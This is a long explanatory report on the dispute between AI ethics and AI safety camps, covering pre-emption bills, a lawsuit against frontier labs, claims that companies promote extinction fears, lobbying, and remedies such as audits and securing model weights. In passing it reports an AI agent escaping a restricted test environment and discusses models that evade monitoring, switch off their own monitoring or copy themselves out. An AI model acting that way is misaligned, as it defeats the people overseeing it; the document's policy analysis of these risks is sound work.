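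On that description, the draft would mainly displace other laws about catastrophic risk, which explains why the angriest critics came from AI safety. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer. Hashim also objected that the department could never set standards for a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules once the state laws were gone.

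A law against biased hiring software would probably survive pre-emption, since it regulates employers and the tools they use, regardless of who made the underlying model. A state law requiring the largest developers to test their chatbots for discrimination is less certain to survive, because it would address a present harm but also govern frontier AI. Cimino conceded that the language on pre-emption was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite it.

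Cimino's account of the politics should worry people who work on present harms more than Anthropic's draft does. He explained that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation. Supporters of a federal law on catastrophic risk may therefore have to accept limits on state powers in exchange, and they might be tempted to give up powers that matter more to other people. Anthropic's draft would mostly override state laws on the same subject as the bill, but a broader bargain could override state laws on deepfakes or automated decisions.

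Yet supporters of the most sweeping attempt at pre-emption so far cited competition with China and the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, not extinction risk. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Groups from both AI ethics and AI safety opposed the ban, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' warnings

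On November 12, 2026, four non-profits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models. Two of the four, Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, did not begin as AI safety organizations. Public Citizen is a consumer group that also campaigns on digital privacy and AI's environmental costs, and the Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online.

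The complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), it challenges practices including developing superintelligence and building AI systems that improve themselves. The plaintiffs cite as evidence the companies' own statements that their technology might someday destroy humanity. They argue that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". Swenson notes that they also cite documented cyberattacks and other harm AI systems have already done. The full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

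Critics in 2023 feared that warnings about extinction would help companies escape regulation. In this case, consumer advocates are trying to use such warnings against the companies whose executives gave them. A court-ordered freeze on development might also limit some present harms, such as AI-assisted hacking, but it would do little about unfair decisions made with existing software.

The suit could also be an example of the diversion that AI ethics researchers warned about, especially if it lasts for years and fails. Public Citizen has a limited number of lawyers, so work on superintelligence leaves them less time for privacy and fraud. Judging whether the suit has diverted the group would require its budgets and caseload. The case has also barely started; when Bot Mutiny described the complaint the next day, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

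## The claim that companies promote extinction fears on purpose

Some critics who call extinction talk a distraction also accuse AI companies of encouraging it because it is good for business. In their view, warning that a product might kill everyone advertises its power. They argue that the warning also turns lawmakers' attention to future systems and makes the people who build those systems look like the only experts worth consulting.

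### The accusation

Timnit Gebru is one of the best-known people to make this accusation. In an October 2026 interview, summarized in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she said that Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei were "marketing their systems as all-knowing, superpowerful, superintelligent" instead of discussing how unreliable they are. She accused them of lobbying for "self-policing" to avoid liability under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Two days earlier, as Goodman (2026) noted in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Musk, Amodei and other executives had joined President Trump at the White House to sign a set of voluntary safety standards, which fits her complaint about self-policing.

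A month later, in an interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, Gebru described the warnings as a coded message that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys" control it and the apocalypse if anyone else does. She thought OpenAI and Anthropic had been "amping up this rhetoric" because they wanted defense contracts and were preparing for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. She added that they were now using the danger as an excuse not to hold an IPO. If holding an IPO and putting it off both count as evidence that companies promote these fears on purpose, it is hard to see what a company could do that would count as evidence against the claim.

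Other critics focus on sales and investment. Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that the warnings also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) interprets them as insiders' claims that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Emily Bender told the BBC that companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental destruction and exploited workers.

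In an older version of the argument, companies promote extinction fears to hold off competitors. A 2023 article in The Conversation pointed out that nearly everything needed to build ChatGPT was already public, so rivals could copy it. A memo apparently leaked from Google said that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", meaning a lasting defense against competition. Safety rules that only rich companies could afford to follow might provide one.

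Some people who dismiss extinction fears explain their spread without claiming that companies planned it. In a 2023 article excerpted by The Living Library, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, said there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. She also said that "ghost stories are contagious" because people find it exciting to be afraid.

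Philip Ball combines the two explanations in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He writes that Silicon Valley "ruthlessly" exploited the public's deference to scientists and promoted a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He thinks the companies succeeded so well that they now seem to believe the myth. According to the essay's subtitle, the industry "imposed" the extinction story, but Ball's account of its history includes Bostrom's 2014 book and Stephen Hawking's prophecies, and neither man was selling AI. His more modest claim, that the industry took advantage of a much older story, is easier to defend.

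### Benefit, intention and success

The accusation contains three claims: that companies benefit from extinction talk, that they promote it for that reason, and that it gets them what they want. A company can benefit from such talk without promoting it, so evidence for the first claim does not establish the second. Nature's 2023 editorial, for example, made only the first claim when it argued that fear of all-powerful AI "works to the advantage of tech firms".

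To show that companies benefit from warning about extinction, a critic would have to compare what they earn, or how strictly governments regulate them, with what would have happened if they had not given the warnings. To show that the warnings succeeded as a strategy, the critic would need similar evidence about the audience, such as investors who paid more because of a warning or legislators who dropped a rule because of one.

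Intention is the hardest part of the claim to establish because it concerns people's reasons. The best evidence would be internal documents or testimony from people who took part in the decisions. Historians of the tobacco industry have both. For example, a 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson reveals the company's purpose in the line "Doubt is our product". Nobody has published a comparable document from an AI company.

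If executives were using fear of extinction as a sales technique, they should sound more frightened in public than in private. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation set off the dispute of September 2026, said that they sounded calmer in the press than in private. This is one person's impression, but it is evidence against the accusation.

Executives who lead the public debate on the ethics of their own products have a conflict of interest, whatever they believe. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, even if she would decide it fairly. The executives' conflict is likewise a good reason to check their claims and to give other people a larger part in the debate, but it doesn't prove that they are insincere.

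### Signatures, lobbying and policy documents

Altman and Amodei both signed the May 2023 extinction statement, as Rolling Stone India reported. Two weeks earlier, Altman had asked a US Senate panel to regulate "increasingly powerful models", a phrase that *Brave (in a) new world* quotes. Both actions fit the theory that companies prefer to discuss future systems. But the statement committed its signatories to nothing, and Geoffrey Hinton signed it after giving up his job at Google, so a signature alone doesn't show whether someone was worried or calculating.

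Lobbying costs money, so it should be good evidence of what companies want. OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarizes a Financial Times report. The companies were trying to limit regulation and to influence rules on data centers and advanced models. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia in the second quarter.

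OpenAI and Anthropic still spend much less on lobbying than Meta, which has been much less alarmed about extinction. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) found that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than the other two companies together had spent in six months. Lobbying reports list amounts and subjects, but companies don't have to disclose which arguments they used, so the records can't show whether anyone mentioned extinction to lawmakers.

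Much more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center calculates in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms. The donors include OpenAI, Anthropic and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. They don't all want the same laws, so the total reflects the industry's overall effort rather than a common plan.

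On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* for mandatory federal rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Lehane, 2026). He wanted the rules to cover only the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems and to leave startups alone. This would be an odd way to keep out competitors, since it would burden OpenAI and spare its smaller rivals. A mild federal law could still help OpenAI if it replaced stricter state laws, a suspicion that Anthropic's leaked draft bill also raised.

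The document supports part of the accusation. It discusses at length models that improve themselves, evade control or help people make biological weapons, but it proposes nothing on biased decisions, lost jobs or artists' copyright. It does cover one present harm. Lehane endorsed a California bill that would require age checks, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots used by children. He also wrote that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now supported, and had reconsidered because of a recent jump in AI's capabilities.

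In April, however, Fortune (2026) had described Lehane as a force behind Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies friendly to the AI industry. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the group's leading donors. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought some of OpenAI's proposals that spring were good but cited this lobbying as a reason for doubt.

The contrast between the policy papers and the donations is the critics' best evidence. It suggests that people at the top of OpenAI want fewer constraints than their warnings seem to call for. But the donations don't show that they issue the warnings in order to get fewer constraints, which is the accusation. The theory also would not predict that OpenAI would oppose SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risk, as it did in 2024, because the theory holds that rules about future disasters are the kind companies prefer.

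### Warnings issued near share sales

The timing of some warnings looks suspicious. Within a fortnight around the start of June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published papers warning that AI was advancing too fast, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) called the tension "hard to miss". On September 12 Amodei published an essay asking AI companies to slow down deliberately. By then Anthropic had committed $517 billion to computing power in eleven months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria doubted that investors would mind the essay, because the companies were not offering to cancel their share sales or stop training models.

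But these companies raised money and issued warnings so often in 2026 that almost any warning would have come close to a share sale. To show that the timing was deliberate, someone would have to check whether warnings became more frequent before companies raised money. OpenAI also did not fit the pattern. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that an IPO would be "ill-advised" at that point, which put OpenAI's off until at least 2027.

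AI-related stocks around the world also fell on the Monday after the essay, so it worked badly as a sales pitch. Investors were probably reacting to the prospect of slower development, not to extinction, and Anthropic's own shares were not publicly traded. Still, investors did not treat the call for a slowdown as good news for the industry.

The most prominent warning came in Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors. It has more than 90 pages of risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) described it as the first in modern history to go so far. The warning is poor evidence of either marketing or sincerity, because American law requires companies to tell investors what could go wrong, and shareholders could sue a company that left out a danger its own founders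 had discussed for years.

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, and the shares ended their first day 17% above the offer price, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). The warning evidently didn't put buyers off, but it may not have attracted any either. Randall reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion to more than $65 billion in the first seven months of the year, which alone would explain the demand for its shares.

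### A fear older than the companies

The fear that AI could wipe out humanity is older than today's AI companies, which is evidence that they did not invent it. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers rebel and exterminate humanity. The modern version of the fear owes more to Bostrom than to any business. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* recounts that his book *Superintelligence* and the Future of Life Institute's first open letter persuaded Coefficient Giving to make AI risk a priority. Coefficient Giving's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, wrote that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about the subject than Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit.

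Gebru's recollections support this history. She told Duran that in 2015 she had asked Musk why he was so worried about AI and whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every single human, but AI could. She said that Musk, Jaan Tallinn and other rich investors had talked this way ever since they got involved in AI, and compared their talk to billionaires' interest in bunkers. She seems to be describing people who are frightened, perhaps for bad reasons, and who also want to be in charge.

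The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long been sympathetic to AI safety, considers the accusation "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), he argues that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that outside experts are just as concerned. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

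These points are enough to reject the idea that companies invented the fear, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that companies exploit it. A company can sincerely believe in the risk and still exaggerate it for commercial gain. Academics also hear what companies say, so some of those surveyed may have picked up their estimates from the industry.

Hinton's case is harder for the critics to explain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs* reports that he said he could not speak freely about AI "as long as I'm paid by Google". If Google had wanted its scientists to spread fear of AI, Hinton would not have needed to leave. He also said that his praise for Google would be more believable once he no longer worked there. People independent of the companies can still have an interest in promoting these fears, though, since authors sell books about extinction and AI safety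 organizations depend on donors who fear it.

### Companies that play the danger down

Some people in the industry have mocked the fear of extinction. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, called it "preposterously ridiculous" in the same article that quoted Whittaker. Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Nick Clegg of Meta were nearly as dismissive. If extinction talk is good publicity for AI companies in general, these executives were arguing against their own companies' interests.

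Dismissing extinction risk could also benefit a company. Meta gave away models that anyone could download and modify, and a government that feared rogue AI might well have restricted this. LeCun and Altman may both have believed what they said. But anyone who infers from Altman's interests that his warnings are insincere would have to treat LeCun's reassurances the same way, and could then trust neither side.

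The tobacco and energy companies in Swoboda and colleagues' comparison played down their dangers because admitting them invited lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. Cigarette makers spent decades denying that smoking caused cancer, and oil companies cast doubt on climate change. AI companies face the same risks, so deliberately promoting fears of extinction would be a gamble.

The comparison with cigarettes has a weakness, because the abilities that might make AI dangerous are also what customers pay for, while smokers don't buy cigarettes to get cancer. A program that can break into a bank's computers can probably also find the flaws in them. In this respect AI companies are more like arms manufacturers, whose products sell because they are dangerous, or security firms, which describe a threat and then offer protection from it. The "good guys" message Gebru describes resembles a security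 firm's pitch. That pitch works best when the threat comes from someone else's AI, but many of the warnings in 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI about systems they were building themselves.

The AI industry's political spending is more conventional. Campaign Legal Center compares it with that of oil and drug companies and says it closely follows the cryptocurrency industry's recent efforts to fend off regulation.

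The warnings have also given the companies' opponents an argument. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* uses the executives' warnings against their own products, and the non-profits behind the November lawsuit quote the companies' statements as evidence. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. If the warnings were meant to keep regulators away, they were not working well by the autumn of 2026. This is stronger evidence about whether the warnings worked than about what the companies intended, because people do make bad plans.

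### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

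Much of the proposal fits the critics' view that companies steer discussion towards the future. It is about systems more capable than people, and it would do nothing for someone whom a hiring program had wrongly rejected. It would also protect OpenAI from being overtaken, since the company argues that cautious laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind. But a company that sincerely feared losing control of AI would want shared rules for the same reason, so OpenAI's motive can't be inferred from the benefit to the company.

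The proposal's demands on OpenAI are more informative, and so far they are very small. Altman and Brockman gave no figure for the first limit, and did not explain who would check that laboratories obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. They did say that in September, when an AI agent got out of a restricted test environment, OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models, "at a real competitive cost". Such a pause is better evidence of sincerity than any essay, if outsiders can confirm how long it lasted and how much it set OpenAI back. A specific limit that OpenAI could not change by itself, enforced by an independent body, would be better evidence still.

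## Whether the two kinds of harm need different remedies

Some measures might both help job applicants rejected by a biased program and make companies less likely to lose control of a powerful system. Where such measures exist, concern about one kind of harm can help people who care about the other. Suppose a legislature has time for only one AI bill this year. If the bill requires companies to admit independent auditors, people who support it because they fear extinction don't delay action on discrimination. But if the legislature must choose between a ban on face recognition and a security standard for the largest laboratories, one group has to wait for the measure it wants.

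Krakovna (2018), in *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, asked which resources the two kinds of work might compete for, beginning with media attention. The answer for remedies depends on the measure.

### Measures that could reduce both

Four proposals could reduce both kinds of harm, though each has a weakness:

| Measure | Present harm | Extinction risk | Main weakness |
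|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find a model that ranks identical résumés differently by name | Find a model that helps with weapons or evades monitoring | Each danger needs its own tests |
| Incident reporting | Reveal a medical program that sends sick patients home | Reveal an AI agent that gets out of a test environment | Discrimination may show up only in statistics, not in any single incident |
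| Liability | Let victims of fraud or defamation sue | Give companies a reason to prevent smaller failures of the same kind | Nobody could sue after an extinction |
| Whistleblower protection | Protect an engineer who reveals hidden evidence of bias | Protect an engineer who reveals that a company ignored signs of lost control | A law may cover only one kind of danger |

Suppose a law lets an outside auditor examine a chatbot before its release. The auditor needs access to the model and the company's own test results, and freedom to publish. These are equally useful for investigating either kind of harm. To look for bias, the auditor can repeat Gao and colleagues' test with paired résumés. To look for more extreme dangers, the auditor might test whether the model will help with a pathogen, or switch off its own monitoring when given the chance.

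Tests for bias and tests for extinction risk have almost nothing in common, and passing one is no evidence of passing the other. Tests for extinction risk are also harder to trust, because nobody can yet observe how a far more capable successor would behave, whereas an auditor can test for bias on the same task that employers give the model. The two sides would therefore share a need for auditors with legal powers more than a need for the same audit. That shared need is still valuable, because companies resist those powers, and whichever side wins them first makes the other's work easier.

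Research on the two fields shows the same partial overlap. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study governance, but ethics researchers treat it mainly as a way to assign liability and hold people accountable, while safety researchers focus more on keeping systems reliable. Both also try to explain what AI systems do. An ethics researcher might want to tell a rejected borrower what to change before applying again, while a safety researcher might trace a model's internal workings to monitor and control it.

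The fields overlap most directly on which values an AI system should follow, but studying the same problem evidently doesn't guarantee agreement about the remedy. Of the 59 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as really bridging the two, 18 dealt with moral reasoning. So did 10 of the 32 papers that openly attacked the other field, some of which expressed doubt that many people's conflicting values could be combined into a single target for a machine.

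### Measures that help with only one

Removing bias from a hiring tool, for example, remedies only present harms. Suppose a program trained on an employer's past decisions recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply but only 18 of every 100 equally qualified women. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rough warning sign of discrimination. The developer deletes the applicants' names, but the program still marks down résumés that mention a women's college or a career break. After the developer retrains it to ignore those clues, it recommends 27 of every 100 women, or 90% of the men's rate.

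Nine more women in every hundred now get a chance at the job, but the change doesn't affect whether a future AI system would resist being shut down. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that similar work on training data has the same limit.

Securing a model's weights has the opposite limitation. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. A laboratory can limit which employees have access to them, keep them on isolated machines, and cap how fast data can leave the building, so that copying such a large file would take long enough for someone to notice. These precautions could stop a hostile government from stealing a dangerous model, and might stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. They could also keep the model away from fraudsters, but they would not make a biased model less biased.

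Even when the two kinds of harm need separate remedies, those remedies don't always compete for staff. The engineers who fix a biased hiring program usually work for a different company from the ones who protect an AI lab's model weights. Competition is more likely within an organization that has a fixed staff, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which dropped its work on bias and kept its work on loss of control.

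### Measures that help with one and worsen the other

The two concerns conflict over some measures. The best-known case is the open release of models, which means publishing a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter them. Suppose a university team wants to know whether a model gives worse medical advice to patients who write in broken English. If the company keeps the weights private, the team needs its permission, and the company can change the model halfway through the study. With published weights, the team can repeat every test, examine the model's internal workings and let others check the results. Open release also weakens a few companies' control over the technology, and Gebru and her coauthors named such control in 2023 as one of the most pressing dangers.

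The same download lets someone else retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse, including questions about making a pathogen, and the company can't recall the copies. This hardly matters if the model provides little more information than a textbook, but if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one malicious user might be enough to cause a catastrophe. The conflict therefore gets worse as models improve.

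Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that safety papers discuss open models mainly as a source of misuse, while ethics papers focus more on who is accountable for them. But the two communities don't divide neatly over whether to publish model weights. People use open image generators to make deepfake pornography, a present harm, and many safety researchers need open weights for their own experiments. One compromise is to give approved researchers access without publishing the weights, but if the company decides whom to approve, its critics still depend on its permission.

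Monitoring causes a similar conflict, because a company that scans every conversation for signs of a planned biological attack also reads its users' private messages.

### Attempts at reconciliation

People began trying to reconcile the two sides almost as soon as the dispute began. In October 2016, the month Crawford and Calo's article appeared in Nature, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that some actions would address both sets of threats (Baum, 2016). He developed the idea in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed dividing people instead into "societalists", who develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who develop it for its own sake.

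Baum suggested that societalists of both kinds work together to make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, study technical problems that arise in both weak and powerful systems, and support policies that would remain useful as the technology changed. He expected good habits to last, so that a researcher who learns to worry about today's medical software may still worry when it is far more capable.

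The technical proposal is the most convincing, because some faults, such as pursuing a goal in a harmful way that the designers did not foresee, occur in systems at every level of ability. The policy proposal is weaker, because one of Baum's examples of a durable rule is "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", and the two sides disagree about which design that is. His new division also leaves out people who develop AI to make money, a serious omission now that companies dominate the field.

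In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that each side would benefit from reading the other's work. People worried about the distant future should care about today's policies and collaborations, which could shape what happens later. People working on current problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. The exchange looks uneven, because a forecast about superintelligence is of little use to a lawyer trying to restore a client's benefits.

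Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the labels themselves caused some of the trouble. They found four distinctions hidden in "near-term" and "long-term":

- **Capabilities:** whether the AI in question exists now or would be much more advanced.
- **Impacts:** whether its effects are immediate or lie far in the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the problem well or have to speculate.
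- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to the largest.

AI systems already in use can have long-term effects. Police face recognition, for example, could change what people expect of privacy for generations. Someone who sorts every problem into "now" or "later" may overlook such effects, which Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected. The label "near-term" also fits discrimination poorly, because discrimination will probably not end soon.

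Clearer labels can't settle every disagreement about remedies. Prunkl and Whittlestone point out that some people think we owe more to those alive today, or to the worst off, than to future generations. People who differ on this could agree about every fact and still fund different remedies.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposed leaving those disagreements unresolved. Stix and Maas borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people agree on what to do without agreeing why. They note that such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. One person might support rules against AI-made disinformation because it deceives voters now, and another because a society that can't agree on facts will respond badly to a catastrophe. Stix and Maas suggested three other areas for cooperation: military AI, protection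 from surveillance and manipulation, and caution about publishing research that others could misuse. The last suggestion was optimistic, given the later dispute over open models.

They also identified three weaknesses. The agreement may collapse when circumstances change, since nobody has worked out its limits. Acting early may cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. And the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI", without committing to anything.

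The 2025 campaign against a ban on enforcing state AI laws fits their model well, because groups from both communities joined it for different reasons. Biden's executive order fits less well because it was more a bargain than an agreement, and bargains are harder to reach when there is room for only one side's demands.

### How present harms might lead to extinction

The case for cooperation would be much stronger if present harms made extinction more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that some might. It uses Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive, even if it doesn't destroy humanity on its own. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

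One example starts with social media. Companies use AI to choose posts that keep people's attention, which tends to favor angry or false ones. People who see many of these posts may stop trusting health officials, and in a pandemic they may refuse masks and vaccines. An engineered virus would then kill more people. In another example, rivalry over AI leads countries to cut corners on safety, and they are still doing so when someone builds a system smarter than people.

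Each step is plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present the whole as a hypothesis and don't estimate how much any step adds to the danger. They also set aside ways AI might reduce the danger, for example by speeding up work on vaccines, so their paper can't show whether current AI makes extinction more likely overall.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could add up to a catastrophe without any superintelligence. In the "decisive" kind of risk, one extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster, as in Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

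Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Convincing fakes have made it hard to know whom to believe, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and false stories about who is to blame make it harder to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into wars.

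Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI for decisive risks, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators to watch their own parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for problems that could spread from one bank to another. A privacy regulator would then be working on extinction risk without having to think about superintelligence.

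Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted it. But those connections also helped the world recover, because scientists in different countries could share data and vaccines. Her scenario also ends in collapse rather than extinction, and it relies on a cyberattack far larger than any so far. It shows how present harms might combine, but not how likely that is.

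### Justice as a means to survival

These accounts could help people who work on present harms win new allies, but they also have drawbacks. A man the police jailed because of a false face match deserves his freedom and an apology whether or not his case affects the survival of humanity. If people fix face recognition because it might contribute to a global collapse, they treat his claim as a means to someone else's end. Harms with no plausible link to a collapse would also drop off the agenda.

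Baum wrote that present cases of racial bias might have "limited long-term effect" compared with a transformative AI, and admitted that ranking problems this way can seem harsh. He found it ironic that the same belief in human equality leads some people to oppose racism and others to ignore it in favor of future generations. Biased hiring has no obvious place in Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account. Kasirzadeh notes that not every social harm could threaten humanity's existence.

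Stix and Maas's approach partly answers the objection, because it lets each side keep its own reasons. Nobody has to justify helping the man in jail by what might happen in 2040. But people's reasons affect what they keep funding when money is short. A donor who funds audits of welfare software mainly to train auditors for superintelligence will probably stop once the auditors have enough practice, even if the software is still cutting people off from benefits.

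Some advice to campaigners raises the same suspicion. Trippenbach and colleagues want them to talk about jobs and children, partly in the hope that the resulting laws will also prevent extinction. Baum recommended emphasizing current problems because they interest more people, and expected some of those people to take up long-term concerns later. Neither plan is dishonest if the campaigners care about both kinds of harm, but people recruited to help children may reasonably want to know about the second aim.

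### The reverse complaint

Some people in AI safety think the reverse, that concern about present harms distracts from extinction risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems, which obviously wouldn't kill everyone, derailed the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most claims about one concern distracting from another are false, but he makes an exception for politics. He thinks AI ethics has given "safety" such a bad name among Republicans in Washington that they won't listen to warnings about extinction, although many take the danger seriously once someone has a chance to explain it.

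These claims need the same kind of evidence as the critics' claims. They require showing that work on extinction risk would have received more attention, money or political support if people had talked less about bias. AI safety funding and research have grown so fast that the field has hardly been derailed, though it might have grown faster. Hoes and Gilardi's article can't settle the question, because its published results cover only the opposite effect, that of extinction-risk warnings on concern about present harms.

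The political version has more evidence for it, since the British and American governments both came to avoid the word "safety". But both kept some work on catastrophic misuse when they dropped work on bias, so officials could evidently tell the two apart. An administration that wanted fewer rules for AI companies might have disliked safety rules regardless of what else "safety" covered. Researchers could test Mowshowitz's view by showing legislative staff a bill on dangerous models with and without a section on discrimination.

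Some people who want to halt AI development also argue that a halt would limit present harms, whereas fixing a racist chatbot does not help anyone control a superintelligence. Richards and colleagues claimed instead that work on known harms may help prevent extinction. Each side counts the side benefits of its own remedy and overlooks those of the other. A halt would leave today's hiring software in use. A law that gave outside auditors access to that software could make it easier to demand the same access to a far more dangerous system.

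## How far the argument depends on extinction being unlikely or remote

Warnings about extinction may take some attention away from biased software and lost jobs, but that is a mistake only if the attention would have done more good there, which depends largely on how likely extinction is. Many critics make this comparison easy by treating extinction as close to impossible. The Jacobin essay that described the warnings as a sales pitch also called extinction a "fantasy". Anyone who accepts that description hardly needs evidence about searches or grants, because even a small diversion of attention would be a loss.

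After collecting such evidence, Grunewald concluded that the two sides were arguing about the wrong thing. Grunewald argued that critics reject extinction risk because they think it is unreal or that nobody can know whether it is real, not because it lies in the future. People in AI safety mostly work on the risk because they think extinction could happen within decades, and would do something else if it were centuries away. Nearly everyone on both sides would make prevention a priority if they came to believe that everyone had a 10% chance of dying in the next few decades, and nobody would want extinction risk in a policy debate if both sides became confident that it was minuscule.

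The claim that the argument depends on how likely extinction is seems convincing when the probability is very high or close to zero. At 1 in 1,000, people could agree on the number and still disagree about what to do. Agreement also wouldn't test the distraction hypothesis, because whether extinction warnings reduce concern about bias doesn't depend on the size of the risk, though far fewer people would care whether they do.

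### Eight million expected deaths

The usual defense of giving a small risk a lot of attention multiplies the chance of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths

That is about as many people as malaria kills in 13 years. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, a blog post that argues against the view in its title, makes the point without the arithmetic by contrasting present harms, which affect some people, with extinction, which would affect everyone. It adds that laws against present harms already exist, while few rules deal with extinction. That is a reasonable argument for new rules about extinction, but a law against discrimination does little for a rejected applicant who can't find out that a program discriminated.

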